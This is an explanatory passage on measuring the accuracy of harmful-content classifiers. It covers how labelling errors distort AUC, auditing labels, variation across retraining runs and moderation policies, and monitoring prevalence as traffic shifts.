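When a harm is rare, even careful labellers can produce more false positives than true ones. Suppose they recognise 90% of threats and wrongly mark only 0.1% of other messages. In a million random messages containing 300 threats, they would correctly label 270 threats and wrongly label about 1,000 harmless messages as threats. Only 21% of the labelled positives would be real, and a classifier with a true AUC of 0.95 would appear to have an AUC of 0.60.

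Labelling mistakes can also make a classifier look better than it is. A classifier trained on the same labellers' work may share their mistakes. In the example of ten messages, if the two mislabelled ones outscored 99% of the negatives, the measured AUC would be 0.958. Labellers who overlook veiled threats also raise the AUC, because they remove the hardest positives from the test.

Chang and colleagues describe several methods for recovering the true ROC curve from imperfect labels. The most direct one treats each labelled group as a mixture of real positives and negatives and solves for the score distribution of each. Their own method also assumes a smooth relationship between the two distributions, which makes the estimates more stable. It requires known values of a and b, for example from a separate audit, and assumes that, among messages of the same true class, labelling mistakes are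 unrelated to scores. Its bootstrap intervals treat a and b as exact, so they leave out any error in those values.

With only ten labelled positives, it is simpler for several experts to recheck all ten. Rechecking only the classifier's apparent mistakes would introduce a new bias. It can only raise the score, because nobody checks the cases where the classifier agrees with a wrong label. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a review of this kind, in which a safety classifier's failures on public benchmarks were sorted into genuine errors, wrong labels and ambiguous cases.

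An audit should therefore include a random sample of labels, chosen regardless of what the classifier predicted. Dobi and colleagues draw their audit items with the same selection probabilities as the main sample, so that the labellers' error rates apply to real traffic. For rare harms, the audit needs many negatives, because even if it finds no mistakes among 3,000 of them, the false-positive rate could still be 0.1%, the rate that produced 1,000 false threats in the example.

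Repeated labelling can also show how much the choice of labeller matters. Dobi and colleagues compared five language-model set-ups with a single human reviewer, using experts' labels as the truth. In one policy area, the models' recall ranged from 14 percentage points below the human's to 4 points above. A bootstrap that keeps one set of labels does not measure this variation.

### Retraining, new policies and new traffic

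Most published intervals also treat the classifier as fixed. *AERIC* (2026), a paper on detecting harmful dialogue while a chatbot is still writing, states that its bootstrap intervals cover the sampling of test items but not retraining or random seeds, the arbitrary starting numbers that make two training runs differ. Such intervals are appropriate for an operator choosing between two finished classifiers, but they are too narrow to support a claim that one training method is better than another.

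To measure this extra variation, developers can train the classifier several times. Abbasi and colleagues included it in their intervals by picking one of the trained versions at random for each bootstrap resample. The versions can differ most on unfamiliar data. When the researchers tested one type of detector on a subject area missing from its training data, every version's threshold failed, but some produced too many alerts and others too few.

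A new moderation policy changes which messages count as positives, so the team has to relabel the test set. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) relabeled data from nine safety data sets under one scheme of 15 categories. Three language models voted on each label, and annotators reviewed the disputed cases. If the classifier hasn't changed, its stored scores remain valid and the team only has to recalculate the results. But a test set enriched under the old policy may contain few examples of newly banned content, so the team may also need a new sample.

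Changes in traffic are harder to anticipate. One partial test is to leave a language, a customer or a month out of training and then measure performance on it. Abbasi and colleagues left out one subject area at a time, such as banking or email. With the threshold set on the remaining areas, the false-positive rate of the detector with the 0.879 AUC rose from 12–32% to 50–72%.

The other approach is to keep drawing new samples. Pinterest labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day for each policy area, which lets it detect changes of about 5% to 6.5% in weekly prevalence. Dobi and colleagues found that in many areas, sampling error contributed less to daily variation than labelling decisions and shifts in topic, whose effects a larger sample would not reduce.

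Rarer harms may have too few positives even for this. *Uncertainty Estimation For Community Standards Violation In Online Social Networks* (Torabi, 2020) describes a network where prevalence was between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. On many days the labelled sample contained no violations, so the system reported an upper limit on prevalence.

Repeated samples can also show how much a classifier's AUC varies over time. Suppose six monthly AUCs average 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.03, and each has a standard error of 0.015. Sampling error explains only a quarter of the variance between months. A 95% prediction interval for the seventh month's AUC would be about ± 0.08, compared with ± 0.03 for a confidence interval from a single month's test set. Even the wider interval is valid only if the seventh month resembles the first six, which it may not if a new form of abuse appears.
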